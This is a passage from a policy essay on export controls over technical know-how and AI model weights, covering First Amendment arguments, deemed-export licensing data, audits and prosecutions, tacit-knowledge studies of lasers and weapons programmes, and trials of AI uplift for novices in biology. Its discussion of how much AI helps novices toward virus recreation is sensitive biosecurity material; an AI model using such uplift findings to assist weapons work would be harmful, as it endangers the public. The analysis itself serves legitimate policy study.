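Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the cases about source code don't help a company that wants to publish model weights. The Sixth Circuit protected Junger's code because programmers could read it. People use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine, and nobody can read them to learn what their developers think.

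An opposing article in Lawfare warns that American free-speech law could defeat AI regulation if legislators don't pay close attention to what they regulate. It divides an AI system into its inputs, its outputs, the algorithms that process them and the model itself. This division is useful because the outputs are often ordinary text, and a rule aimed at the model may really be an attempt to control what the text contains.

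EFF, the digital-rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, argues that the 2026 export controls on AI models raise the same speech concerns as the encryption controls did. It finds such controls especially suspect when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards. One company, Legion LegalTech, has sued over the June 2026 order on two Claude models. EFF's comparison is fair with respect to the licensing process, but EFF overstates how settled the encryption victories were.

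I doubt that the dispute will depend on whether anyone can read the weights. Judges have already accepted that something can be speech and still be regulated for what it does. In 2001, a federal appeals court in New York treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it. The harder question is why the government wants to restrict a model. If officials fear that it will break into computer networks by itself, they are worried about what it does, as they were with Karn's disk. If they fear that it will explain to a chemist how to make a nerve agent, the danger comes from what the chemist reads and understands. A court might then treat the restriction as one on content, which is much harder for the government to defend. AI systems that do research raise both concerns.

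The strength of a constitutional challenge also depends on how the weights are transferred. If an American company privately sends its weights to a foreign weapons laboratory under a contract, the government could rely on Edler and would probably win, even if weights are speech. If the company posts the same weights for anyone to download, a licence requirement looks much more like the one Bernstein challenged. The company's constitutional claim is stronger in this second case, even though the laboratory can still get the weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

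### Licensing weights with safeguards

Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether AI model weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. These protections would make the system more likely to survive if a court later decides that weights are speech, and would give developers a fairer process even if it decides that they aren't.

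Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, provides an American legal model for such protections. The Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to ban a film, and prove there that the ban was justified. The Justice Department similarly advised in 1978 that licensing of cryptographic information might be constitutional if the standards were precise and the government had to seek prompt court review. For model weights, the protections could include a published capability threshold, a deadline of a few weeks for licensing decisions, and a duty on the government to defend any refusal before a judge.

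Such a system would differ sharply from ordinary export licensing, in which the applicant waits and has little chance to challenge a refusal. The law barred Karn from even asking a court whether his disk belonged on the list. The safeguards would benefit developers and require officials to state in writing what harm they fear.

They would be difficult to operate, though. A judge would have to assess a model's dangers in weeks, perhaps from secret evidence. After reading the affidavits in the Progressive case, Warren remarked that wise and patriotic people could hold "diametrically opposite opinions" on the issues, and experts on AI disagree at least as much. A deadline also requires a rule for what happens if the government misses it. If the developer may then publish, nobody can recall the weights, but if the developer must keep waiting, the deadline offers very little protection.

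## Licence records, audits and prosecutions

Most decisions about controlled know-how never reach a judge, but many leave traces in licensing statistics, audit reports and criminal files.

### How many people get a deemed-export licence

The licensing totals in BIS's annual reports combine deemed exports with ordinary shipments. BIS publishes the deemed-export figures in a separate series. Its *Deemed Export Licensing Archive* lists editions going back to 2014, and in April 2024 the newest edition on its website covered 2018 to 2022.

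*What Are Deemed Exports*, by the freight company Cargo Export USA, reproduces some of BIS's 2021 figures in a table. BIS processed 942 deemed-export applications that year. It approved 281 for Chinese nationals, 182 for Iranians, 99 for Indians, 32 for Mexicans and smaller numbers for other nationalities. The table seems to contain a misprint lower down, but the company links to BIS's own document for the total and the Chinese figure. The listed approvals add up to about 720, so BIS must have returned or refused the other 220 or so, or approved them for nationalities that the table omits.

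Deemed-export applications are few compared with the number of foreign workers in the United States. American immigration officials estimated that about 583,000 people were authorised to work on H-1B skilled-worker visas in September 2019, or roughly 620 for every application. This count excludes foreign students and researchers on other visas.

Most H-1B workers never need controlled technology, and many of those who do are from countries that can receive it without a licence, so the ratio is not evidence that hundreds of thousands of employers broke the law. Indians receive about 70% of H-1B approvals and Chinese nationals about 12%, yet Chinese nationals received almost three times as many deemed-export licences. The Iranian figure is high for such a small group because very little controlled technology can go to Iran without a licence. The number of licences for each nationality therefore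 depends more on the controls that apply to that country than on its share of the workforce.

The totals have also barely changed in 20 years. BIS approved 822 deemed-export applications in fiscal year 2001. In fiscal year 2002 it approved 777 licences of all kinds for China and reported that 40% of them, or about 310, were deemed exports. That is slightly more than the 281 it approved for Chinese nationals in 2021, although the number of Chinese students at American universities had grown about fivefold. Governments have since removed many older computers and chips from their control lists, which must partly explain why approvals didn't grow with enrolment, but the published figures don't show whether it is the full explanation.

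Electronics, computing and telecommunications dominated the deemed-export licences of the early 2000s. Ordinary transfers abroad now seem to account for much more licensed know-how. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* reports 1,459 approved applications for military aircraft technology alone.

### Approval rates and waiting times

The overall figures combine goods, software and technology. The 2022 figures come from BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report*, and the latest come from its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, whose licensing summary does not break down decisions.

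| Year | Applications | Approved | Returned without action | Refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2002 | 10,767 | 81% | 17% | 2% | Not given |
| Fiscal 2022 | 40,765 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 37 days |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | 13% | 2% | 38 days |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 62 days |

The refusal rate of 2%, which makes the system look permissive, depends on who applies. Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade publication, noted that most firms don't apply for China licences if they expect a refusal. The cautious Oregon chip company with a Chinese engineer might well drop the idea and never appear in the statistics. The rate also depends on whether returned applications are counted, as CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* points out. In fiscal year 2023, BIS approved 85% of all the applications it processed, but 98% of those it either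 approved or refused. CSET's own chart of decisions on China leaves out deemed exports.

Licence applications involving China took about 90 days on average in 2022, compared with 43 for other countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*. The number of applications for China fell by 26% that year, which a BIS official attributed partly to tougher enforcement.

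Exporters report much longer waits than BIS does. In a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents said their reviews took more than 180 days on average, and a third reported more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with bad experiences had more reason to reply. Still, both figures could be accurate, because BIS's average covers the applications it processed, and one that has been pending for a year may not count until it is decided.

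Only one of these surveys covers deemed exports separately. In *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, Zheng (2026) reports that seven of the 20 responding companies (35%) cited delays in deemed-export licences, and that some described unjustified rejections and trouble staffing research projects.

Congress has asked for more detail, though probably not about employees. A law signed in August 2025 requires BIS to report each applicant, recipient, item, value and decision every year, with the first report due in August 2026. Export Compliance Daily (2025) explains that the requirement covers only recipients who are in arms-embargoed countries and are also on BIS's Entity List of restricted parties or its list of military end users. A Chinese engineer working in Oregon would normally not be in such a country or on either list.

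### The first audits and the Augustine committee

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the deemed-export system in 2002. It found that the Commerce Department had refused only three deemed-export applications in fiscal year 2001. To find people who might need a licence, the Department screened visa applications from abroad and sent 160 cases to its field offices to investigate, but it had no system for tracking the outcomes. It didn't screen people already in the United States who were changing to an H-1B visa.

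Nearly every licence came with security conditions, such as limits on which files the employee could see, but GAO also found that officials rarely visited companies to check that these were followed. It recommended that the Department use data on people changing immigration status and monitor the riskiest licences.

In 2004 the Commerce Department's Inspector General recommended two changes to the rules. BIS would judge people by their country of birth instead of their latest citizenship or permanent residency, and technology would count as "use" technology if it covered any one of the six activities, from operation to refurbishing, instead of all six. The second change would have affected ordinary laboratories most, because a student might have needed a licence just to learn to operate a controlled instrument. BIS asked for comments in 2005, received more than 300, and dropped both ideas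 in 2006.

It then set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, 12 people from industry, universities and government under Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. The committee held public hearings around the country and reported in December 2007. It concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it. Its main proposals were to:

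- Control far fewer technologies and protect them better, with outside experts reviewing the list every year.
- Judge people on their wider ties, including past residence and present activities, instead of on their latest passport alone.
- Let "trusted entities" with good internal controls share technology among their staff without separate licences.

The committee relied mostly on testimony and expert judgement, and had no measurement of how much technology was leaking. Its criticism of the passport rule is still persuasive, but the proposed replacement would have required employers or officials to investigate people's loyalties, which Japan's experience suggests is difficult.

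BIS adopted little of this. It created a standing committee of outside experts on emerging technology in 2008, but kept the deemed-export rule and the latest-passport test. BIS now accepts foreign companies' screening of staff for "substantive contacts", which resembles the earlier committee's approach.

GAO returned to the subject in 2011 and compared deemed-export licences with visas for specialist workers from countries of concern. There were few licences relative to visas, but the comparison couldn't show how many of the workers had required a licence. GAO again wanted the Department to make better use of immigration data. That February the government added the statement about export licences to the H-1B petition, which made employers consider whether they needed a licence and gave officials a signed answer to check.

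### Audits of universities and of China licences

GAO has reviewed universities separately. In 2006 it interviewed officials at research universities and found that they mostly relied on the fundamental-research exclusion. It criticised the Commerce and State Departments for not assessing where universities were vulnerable. In 2020 it visited nine universities and compared their procedures with official compliance guidelines. Some had gaps in risk assessment, training and internal audits, and staff complained that the government's guidance suited companies better than universities. GAO recommended guidance written for universities.

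In a third review, in 2022, GAO examined the agencies that investigate leaks. More than two million foreign students and scholars studied at American universities in 2019, so agents couldn't visit everyone. GAO made eight recommendations, mostly about using shared information on risk to decide which universities to approach first.

BIS started an outreach programme for universities that summer. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, said in March 2023 that it had picked 20 institutions with ties to listed foreign universities, major defence research centres, or work on sensitive technologies. BIS assigned each university its own agent, who met with it every quarter. The programme had grown to 29 universities by the end of fiscal year 2023. It broadly follows GAO's advice, but the number of universities visited doesn't show whether fewer students received controlled technology unlawfully.

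The most recent audit to touch on deemed exports concerned licences for China. Commerce OIG (2024) counted 24,048 applications in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and found officials' review of them adequate. BIS approved 17,801, or 74%. The auditors examined 76 of the approvals and found that none broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If they chose the 76 at random, the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%, or some 700 licences.

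The same auditors were less comfortable with BIS's decision in October 2022 to exempt some deemed exports of advanced computing and chip-making technology from licensing. The exemption let companies show that technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without applying for a licence. An audit of licence files can't assess these releases because they don't generate any. GAO's 2025 review of BIS didn't assess them either, as it examined staffing, workforce planning and information sharing among agencies.

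### Fourteen cases from King's College London

Scott and colleagues at King's College London compiled a catalogue of intangible transfers that describes cases from universities and research institutes. Seven concern institutions and seven concern individual researchers. The table lists five of these cases.

| Case | What was at stake | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean students at a UN-affiliated space centre in India | Courses in space science | UN experts investigated |
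| Imperial College London and the University of Birmingham | Materials research with a Chinese state aerospace group | *Financial Times* article |
| Chinese doctoral student in Norway | Research relevant to hypersonic vehicles | Norwegian security service |
| Two doctoral students, who were cousins | Military sensors for China | Undercover agents |
| Yu Long, a research-centre employee | Documents on titanium for military aircraft engines | Airport search of his luggage |

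The Indian case shows that teaching can go unnoticed for years. The centre admitted 30 North Korean students between 1996 and 2016, and the UN experts found that several had ties to North Korea's sanctioned weapons programmes. The centre had checked applicants against the UN sanctions list, but this doesn't identify students whose employers become important later. The centre said it had since taken steps to keep North Korean students out of the relevant courses.

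The British case may not have involved a violation. An institute that worked with both universities had been on an American watch list for supplying Iran's missile programme. Imperial had consulted British export officials before the work began, and described it as fundamental research that would be exempt even if the technology were on the control list. One project used a high-velocity gun to test how materials withstand impacts, a type of equipment also relevant to nuclear weapons. Scott and colleagues thought the risk of a leak to Iran was small, and said whether anybody broke the law depended on facts that were not public.

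The catalogue shows the variety of transfers, but its cases aren't a representative sample. Each became public through a newspaper, an investigation or a court, and the authors chose them partly for their lessons. Several don't show an unlawful transfer of knowledge. Ron Fouchier got his licence for the bird-flu paper, and the cousins went to prison over sensors, which are physical goods. The authors were looking specifically for intangible transfers, but the cases they found often involved something tangible.

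### J. Reece Roth

John Reece Roth, a plasma expert at the University of Tennessee, worked with Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company, on an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators for small military drones. The actuators use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to change the airflow over a wing, so an aircraft can steer with fewer moving flaps.

Roth employed two graduate students on the contract. At first, Truman Bonds, an American, was to handle the restricted data at the company while Xin Dai, who was Chinese, did less sensitive work at the university. The arrangement broke down because the two halves of the project depended on each other, and Dai received the weekly reports with restricted results. When Dai was about to leave, Roth proposed replacing him with an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar.

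The university's export-control officer, Robin Witherspoon, told Roth in 2006 that the data were under export control and that he couldn't share them with foreign students or take them to China. He went to China on a lecture tour anyway, with project material in his luggage and on his computer. While he was there, he had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account. When he came home, federal agents questioned him and examined his computer.

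Roth argued that the project's data weren't yet covered by the munitions list, because the work was still at the testing stage, and that he hadn't meant to break the law. In September 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The company and one of its physicists, Daniel Sherman, pleaded guilty. Sherman received 14 months.

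The Sixth Circuit upheld Roth's convictions in January 2011, holding that the munitions list covered the data even at that stage. It also settled what "wilfully" meant in the arms-export law, at least for its four states. Prosecutors had to prove that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the list. They also didn't have to prove that China or Iran gained anything from the data.

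Roth's case is weak evidence about ordinary professors who talk to foreign students. It was unusually easy to prove because the Air Force was paying for a weapon, the contract restricted the data, and the university had warned him. The evidence also consisted largely of written reports, emails and files. If Roth had only explained the results to Dai at a whiteboard, prosecutors would have needed Roth, Dai or someone else in the room to describe the conversation.

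### Cases from 2024 to 2026

BIS lists 63 convictions from its investigations in fiscal year 2025, plus two that a court has sealed. Twenty-eight of the 63 involved guns, ammunition or their parts, and many others involved aircraft or electronics. Only three of the case descriptions mention data or technology, and all three cases also involved something other than know-how.

In October 2024 a judge sentenced Yuksel Senbol, a Florida businesswoman, to 15 months in prison and ordered her to pay $296,781 in restitution. BIS describes the offence as passing technical data related to the US Air Force to a foreign national. Prosecutors said she had let a partner in Turkey control her computer remotely, which got him past a system that allowed access to military drawings only from computers in the United States. He used the drawings to make parts, and she sold them to the US military, misrepresenting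 where they were made. The drawings could have stayed on her computer throughout, but the parts provided physical evidence and failed the military's tests.

In May 2025, Liming Li, a software engineer in California, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, fined $14,000 and ordered to pay $17,674 in restitution. He had taken source code for industrial measurement software and used it in a business with a Chinese company. Security staff at one of his employers had caught him copying files when he was losing his job. He was convicted of possessing trade secrets, so counts of convictions under the export laws would not include his case.

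The largest case was against Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software. Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 to exporting hardware, software and chip-design technology without a licence to a customer that was China's National University of Defense Technology under another name. It admitted to 61 violations and faced combined penalties of $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Its lawyers had linked the customer to the university and worked to end the relationship, but the company then exported to an associated business. The settlement doesn't show how much of the penalty was for technology.

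Some cases end in a fine rather than prison. According to a BIS summary, the agency fined a 3D-printing company $2.77 million in connection with sending controlled blueprints to China. In another case in the summary, an administrator at a NASA contractor pleaded guilty after secretly supplying aeronautics software to a Chinese university.

These cases are better evidence of which transfers leave a trail than of which are most common. None of the 2025 cases was mainly about an engineer teaching a foreign colleague, although the Bucy task force thought that kind of contact transferred the most know-how.

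### Why a conversation is hard to detect

An exporter who ships a machine leaves evidence in the invoice, the customs declaration and the machine itself. BIS made 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025, and carried out 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries. All but 54 of those checks came after shipment. An official visiting a factory can see whether a machine is still there, but has no comparable way to check what an engineer told the staff.

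Transfers of know-how vary in how much of a record they leave. Axelrod warned universities that sensitive research could leave by email, over Zoom or when someone looks at a manufacturing schematic. An email usually leaves a copy, but a video call may leave only a record that it took place. Looking at a schematic may leave no record, even at a company with a technology control plan.

Investigators therefore depend heavily on other people. A colleague may report a suspicious request, or a rejected business partner may report a rival. Border officers may search laptops, but this helps only if they choose the right travellers. A company may find a problem during an audit or when a buyer examines its books, and report itself in the hope of a smaller penalty. In 2026 the Justice Department declined to charge the German manufacturer Bosch in a case concerning sensors and software, citing the company's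 self-report and cooperation, although BIS fined it about $36 million.

Training can also reveal violations. Axelrod described an Ivy League university that had sent animal pathogens abroad without the required licences and realised this only when staff attended a session on export controls. The university had shipping records to consult, but a professor who realises in training that last year's lab meeting was an export may have only a calendar entry as a record, and may have a strong reason not to mention the meeting.

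These channels are more likely to catch people who travel, write things down, quarrel with colleagues or work for organisations with compliance staff. They are least likely to catch two careful people who trust each other, a description that fits deliberate transfers better than accidental ones.

### Obedience or blindness

The small number of recorded violations could mean that most people obey the rules or that officials can't detect most violations, and the records don't show which. Three cases in a year would imply about six unlawful releases of know-how if officials detect half of them, but about 3,000 if they detect one in a thousand.

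A rise in enforcement cases could come from more violations, more agents or a change in priorities. BIS reported 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, and sees this as restoring deterrence. BIS's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review* counts 26 criminal cases from a joint task force on sensitive technology since it began in 2023. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2026 and has asked for a further $215 million, so the number of cases may well rise again even if behaviour stays the same.

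The most direct test would be for officials to inspect a random sample of employers who said on an H-1B petition that they didn't need an export licence. Inspectors would compare each worker's duties in practice with the control list and the access logs. If they found no missing licences in 300 inspections, the true rate of missing licences would probably be below 1%. If they found 30, the low number of prosecutions would clearly reflect poor detection.

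Officials could also estimate the total number of violations by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose employers report 40 unlawful releases in an amnesty, inspections of the same employers find 30, and six appear on both lists. The employers reported a fifth of the releases that inspectors found, which suggests that they reported about a fifth of all releases and that the total is about 200. This estimate would be too low if both methods tended to find the same careless companies.

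The 2011 change to the H-1B form allows a partial test with existing data. If many employers had been overlooking the rule, licence applications should have jumped once employers had to sign a statement about it. The similar totals for 2001 and 2021 don't suggest a large and lasting jump, but the control list changed in between, and some employers may sign without checking. BIS could reduce the effect of changes to the list by looking at first-time applicants in the months around the form change.

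Inspections and licence data would still miss a colleague who explains a controlled step over lunch. An anonymous survey might pick up some of those conversations by asking engineers whether they had shared controlled know-how they shouldn't have. Each engineer would toss a coin in private, answer "yes" on heads and answer truthfully on tails. Nobody could tell whether a particular "yes" was an admission or the result of the toss, but if 55% of a large group said "yes", about 10% had probably done so. The survey would miss people who didn't realise that the conversation was an export.

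## Histories and experiments on whether written knowledge is enough

An engineer who explains a controlled step over lunch gives away more if the listener could not have learned it from a manual.

The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today, define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and so pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and that perhaps nobody can. Whether it can be put into words matters for export controls, because one careful memo could release a step that nobody had bothered to write down, but if nobody can write the step down, the recipient has to spend time with someone who knows it.

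### Lasers in British laboratories

The best-known study of tacit knowledge is about the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and, later, people at the North American laboratories that had helped them. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no laboratories he had missed.

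Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and their sources included internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked at one. Decades later, in a published conversation with Fetz, Collins called it "a very clean result" that everyone with a working laser had spent time with other people who had one. The result in the original paper is less clean, because many attempts failed even after a visit.

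Collins told Physics Today that a laser's circuit diagram shows a wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire can be. A builder who has only the diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire is then too long, its inductance slows the current, and the laser doesn't work. A builder who has visited another laboratory copies the metal frame that holds the capacitor close to the electrode.

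"Keep the wire short" is easy to write down once somebody knows that it matters, but even the people with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found such precision impossibly difficult. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both were completely successful.

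The physicists withheld some information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves that its authors did something, but never contains enough for anyone else to do it. Rival laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. It is therefore impossible to tell from the study which knowledge the physicists couldn't write down and which they chose to withhold. A newcomer needed someone's help in either case, but the barrier lasts much longer if nobody can write the knowledge down. By 1974 a journal had printed unusually full instructions, with scale drawings and part numbers. When an American laboratory decided to follow them, its staff began by telephoning the authors.

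Collins also noticed that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. The usefulness of a controlled document should also depend partly on the recipient's expertise. The recipe for a gate-all-around transistor may be of little use to a new company, but it could save months for a competitor whose engineers already make something similar.

Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Nobody in the West managed to repeat the result until 1999, about 20 years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributed at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

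### Nuclear designers and bioweapons programmes

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapon designers for a 1995 article and compared their recollections with the history of national programmes. The designers put great weight on judgement, acquired over years of working with older colleagues and checking their predictions against tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for a generation, some of the knowledge would disappear with the people who held it. A later programme would then have to reinvent part of the technology, even if it had the old documents.

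They also pointed to countries that took years to build a bomb after others had already built one. The Soviet Union had stolen information about the American design, yet it needed about four years after the war to test its own bomb. This is weaker evidence than the interviews, because a bomb programme needs much more than knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists nuclear material, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project among the prerequisites. These would have taken years to assemble even with perfect instructions. The interviews are also open to doubt, because designers had a professional interest in saying that nobody could replace them or their tests.

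Biological weapons programmes needed less heavy industry, so their failures are harder to blame on a shortage of material. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that a programme can gather the necessary information and expertise and still fail. For a later book, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives on several state and terrorist programmes. She found that the work was slow and expensive, and rarely achieved what its sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms respond to small differences in handling, so the people doing the work needed a lot of specialised knowledge.

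Her explanation has as much to do with management as with individual skill. *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that scientists' need to create knowledge and pass it to colleagues conflicts with a covert programme's need to keep teams apart to avoid detection. So hiring an expert may not be enough either if the expert can't talk to the people who have to use the advice. This complicates the case for controls on people as well as the case for controls on documents.

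Her evidence comes from a few programmes, most of them secret and poorly documented. A programme can also disappoint its sponsors and still be dangerous. The barrier may also change with technology. Revill and Jefferson, writing about bioterrorism, think changes in communications have partly eroded tacit knowledge, which is plausible given how much technique people can now watch on video. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in a 2024 podcast, summarised by George Mason University (2024), that even AI does not overcome the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

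### An engineer who changed chip companies

Chip companies have long competed for engineers who know how to make a process work. Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager at Taiwan's largest chip maker, TSMC, left in 2009 and joined its South Korean rival Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, alleging that he had disclosed trade secrets. In August 2015, Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year.

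In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, the leading Chinese chip maker. SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometre chips in 2019. In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken the company's technology from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, and that this would normally take a decade or more. He stayed at SMIC in the end.

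Liang's resignation letter is not a neutral source on his importance. SMIC also had experienced engineers and foreign machines, and nobody knows how fast it would have advanced without him. The companies' behaviour is better evidence, since Samsung and SMIC gave him senior jobs and TSMC went to court over his employment. TSMC relied on employment and trade-secret law, and Liang had been at Samsung for about four years by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

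### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, tested how far people could get without a teacher. It hired three physicists with recent doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the work from May 1964 to April 1967. "Nth country" meant whichever country might be next to get the bomb. According to the declassified statement of aims that Nautilus quotes, the design had to be credible enough to give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

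The physicists produced a design in three years, and the laboratory judged it credible. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtained some of the records, quotes one participant calling the work "truly a do-it-yourself project". According to press accounts based on interviews with the participants, the weapon would have been expected to explode with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb if built and tested.

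The experiment tested whether capable people could produce a design. Nobody obtained the material, made the parts or found out whether the result worked. This is a large omission given Collins's study, in which several laboratories built devices that looked like lasers but didn't work.

The participants also had help beyond open sources. Years of university training had taught them to read physics papers critically and recognise a bad calculation. According to their later accounts in the press, they could also describe in writing a test they wanted, and a go-between would return with results without saying whether anyone had run it. A team in a small country would have had to do such tests itself. The public version of the laboratory's report is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check how strictly the laboratory judged the design.

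Even so, three beginners reproduced a closely guarded design without seeing any classified documents. Secrecy about the design alone would have delayed a determined country by a few years at most. Most of the protection would have had to come from other obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting the material and the skill to work with it.

### A trial with AI and no teacher

An AI model can give advice after an experiment fails, as the active teachers at the top of the Bucy ranking can. The question is whether its advice is good enough to replace a person.

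Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a physical laboratory of whether AI models help novices do biology. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took four hours of training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group.

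The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The first task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The organisers gave the participants goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions or teacher. The participants had to work out which materials to use from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

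The main outcome, which the team chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks: average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| All three core tasks: result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells to the required standard: everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells to the required standard: regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

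The difference on the main outcome is well within the range expected from chance. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The secondary results tend to favour the AI group. It did better on four of the five individual tasks and grew its cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. They devised this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

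Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own commentary, concludes that there was probably no large effect. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, published a commentary by one of the trial's senior authors, who reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He warns that a trial measures a model together with its user, and that many users may be slow to learn what a model can do. In this trial, two in five of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

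The results from the group without AI show what people can learn from published sources. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult, since students usually learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how somebody holds a flask, and once anyone can watch it, it is as free from control under the EAR as a published paper.

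### Missing skill or bad advice

The low completion rate could mean that the novices lacked manual skill or that they followed bad instructions. To find out, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). Their analysis concentrates on one task, which involved joining pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method on a computer, then join the pieces at the bench.

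Only 29 people in the AI group went to the bench with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis recorded 56 people as having requested the right materials, which implied a success rate about half as high and made bench skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used those in their last attempt, and others chose an unsuitable method.

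Models had often given the wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. This weakens the case that the trial measured a fixed barrier of tacit skill. Some barrier remains, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The other 12 (41%) succeeded, but the 29 may have been more careful than the rest of the participants, so 41% may overstate how many of the rest would have succeeded with better advice.

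Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind much of this analysis, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a long procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. The estimates come from the team's laboratory experience, not from measurement, but they fit the trial reasonably well. Participants had 156 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, and most learned one basic skill while very few completed the whole sequence.

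On this account, an export control on expert troubleshooting protects more than one on basic training, which protects little because a patient beginner can manage without the trainer. The law doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of know-how.

### Newer models and a missing comparison

The models in the trial are more than a year old and far behind the current ones, so its main result is a poor guide to what AI can do in a laboratory today. Some other tests were already less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of the institute's testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone, though writing a procedure is different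 from carrying it out. Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

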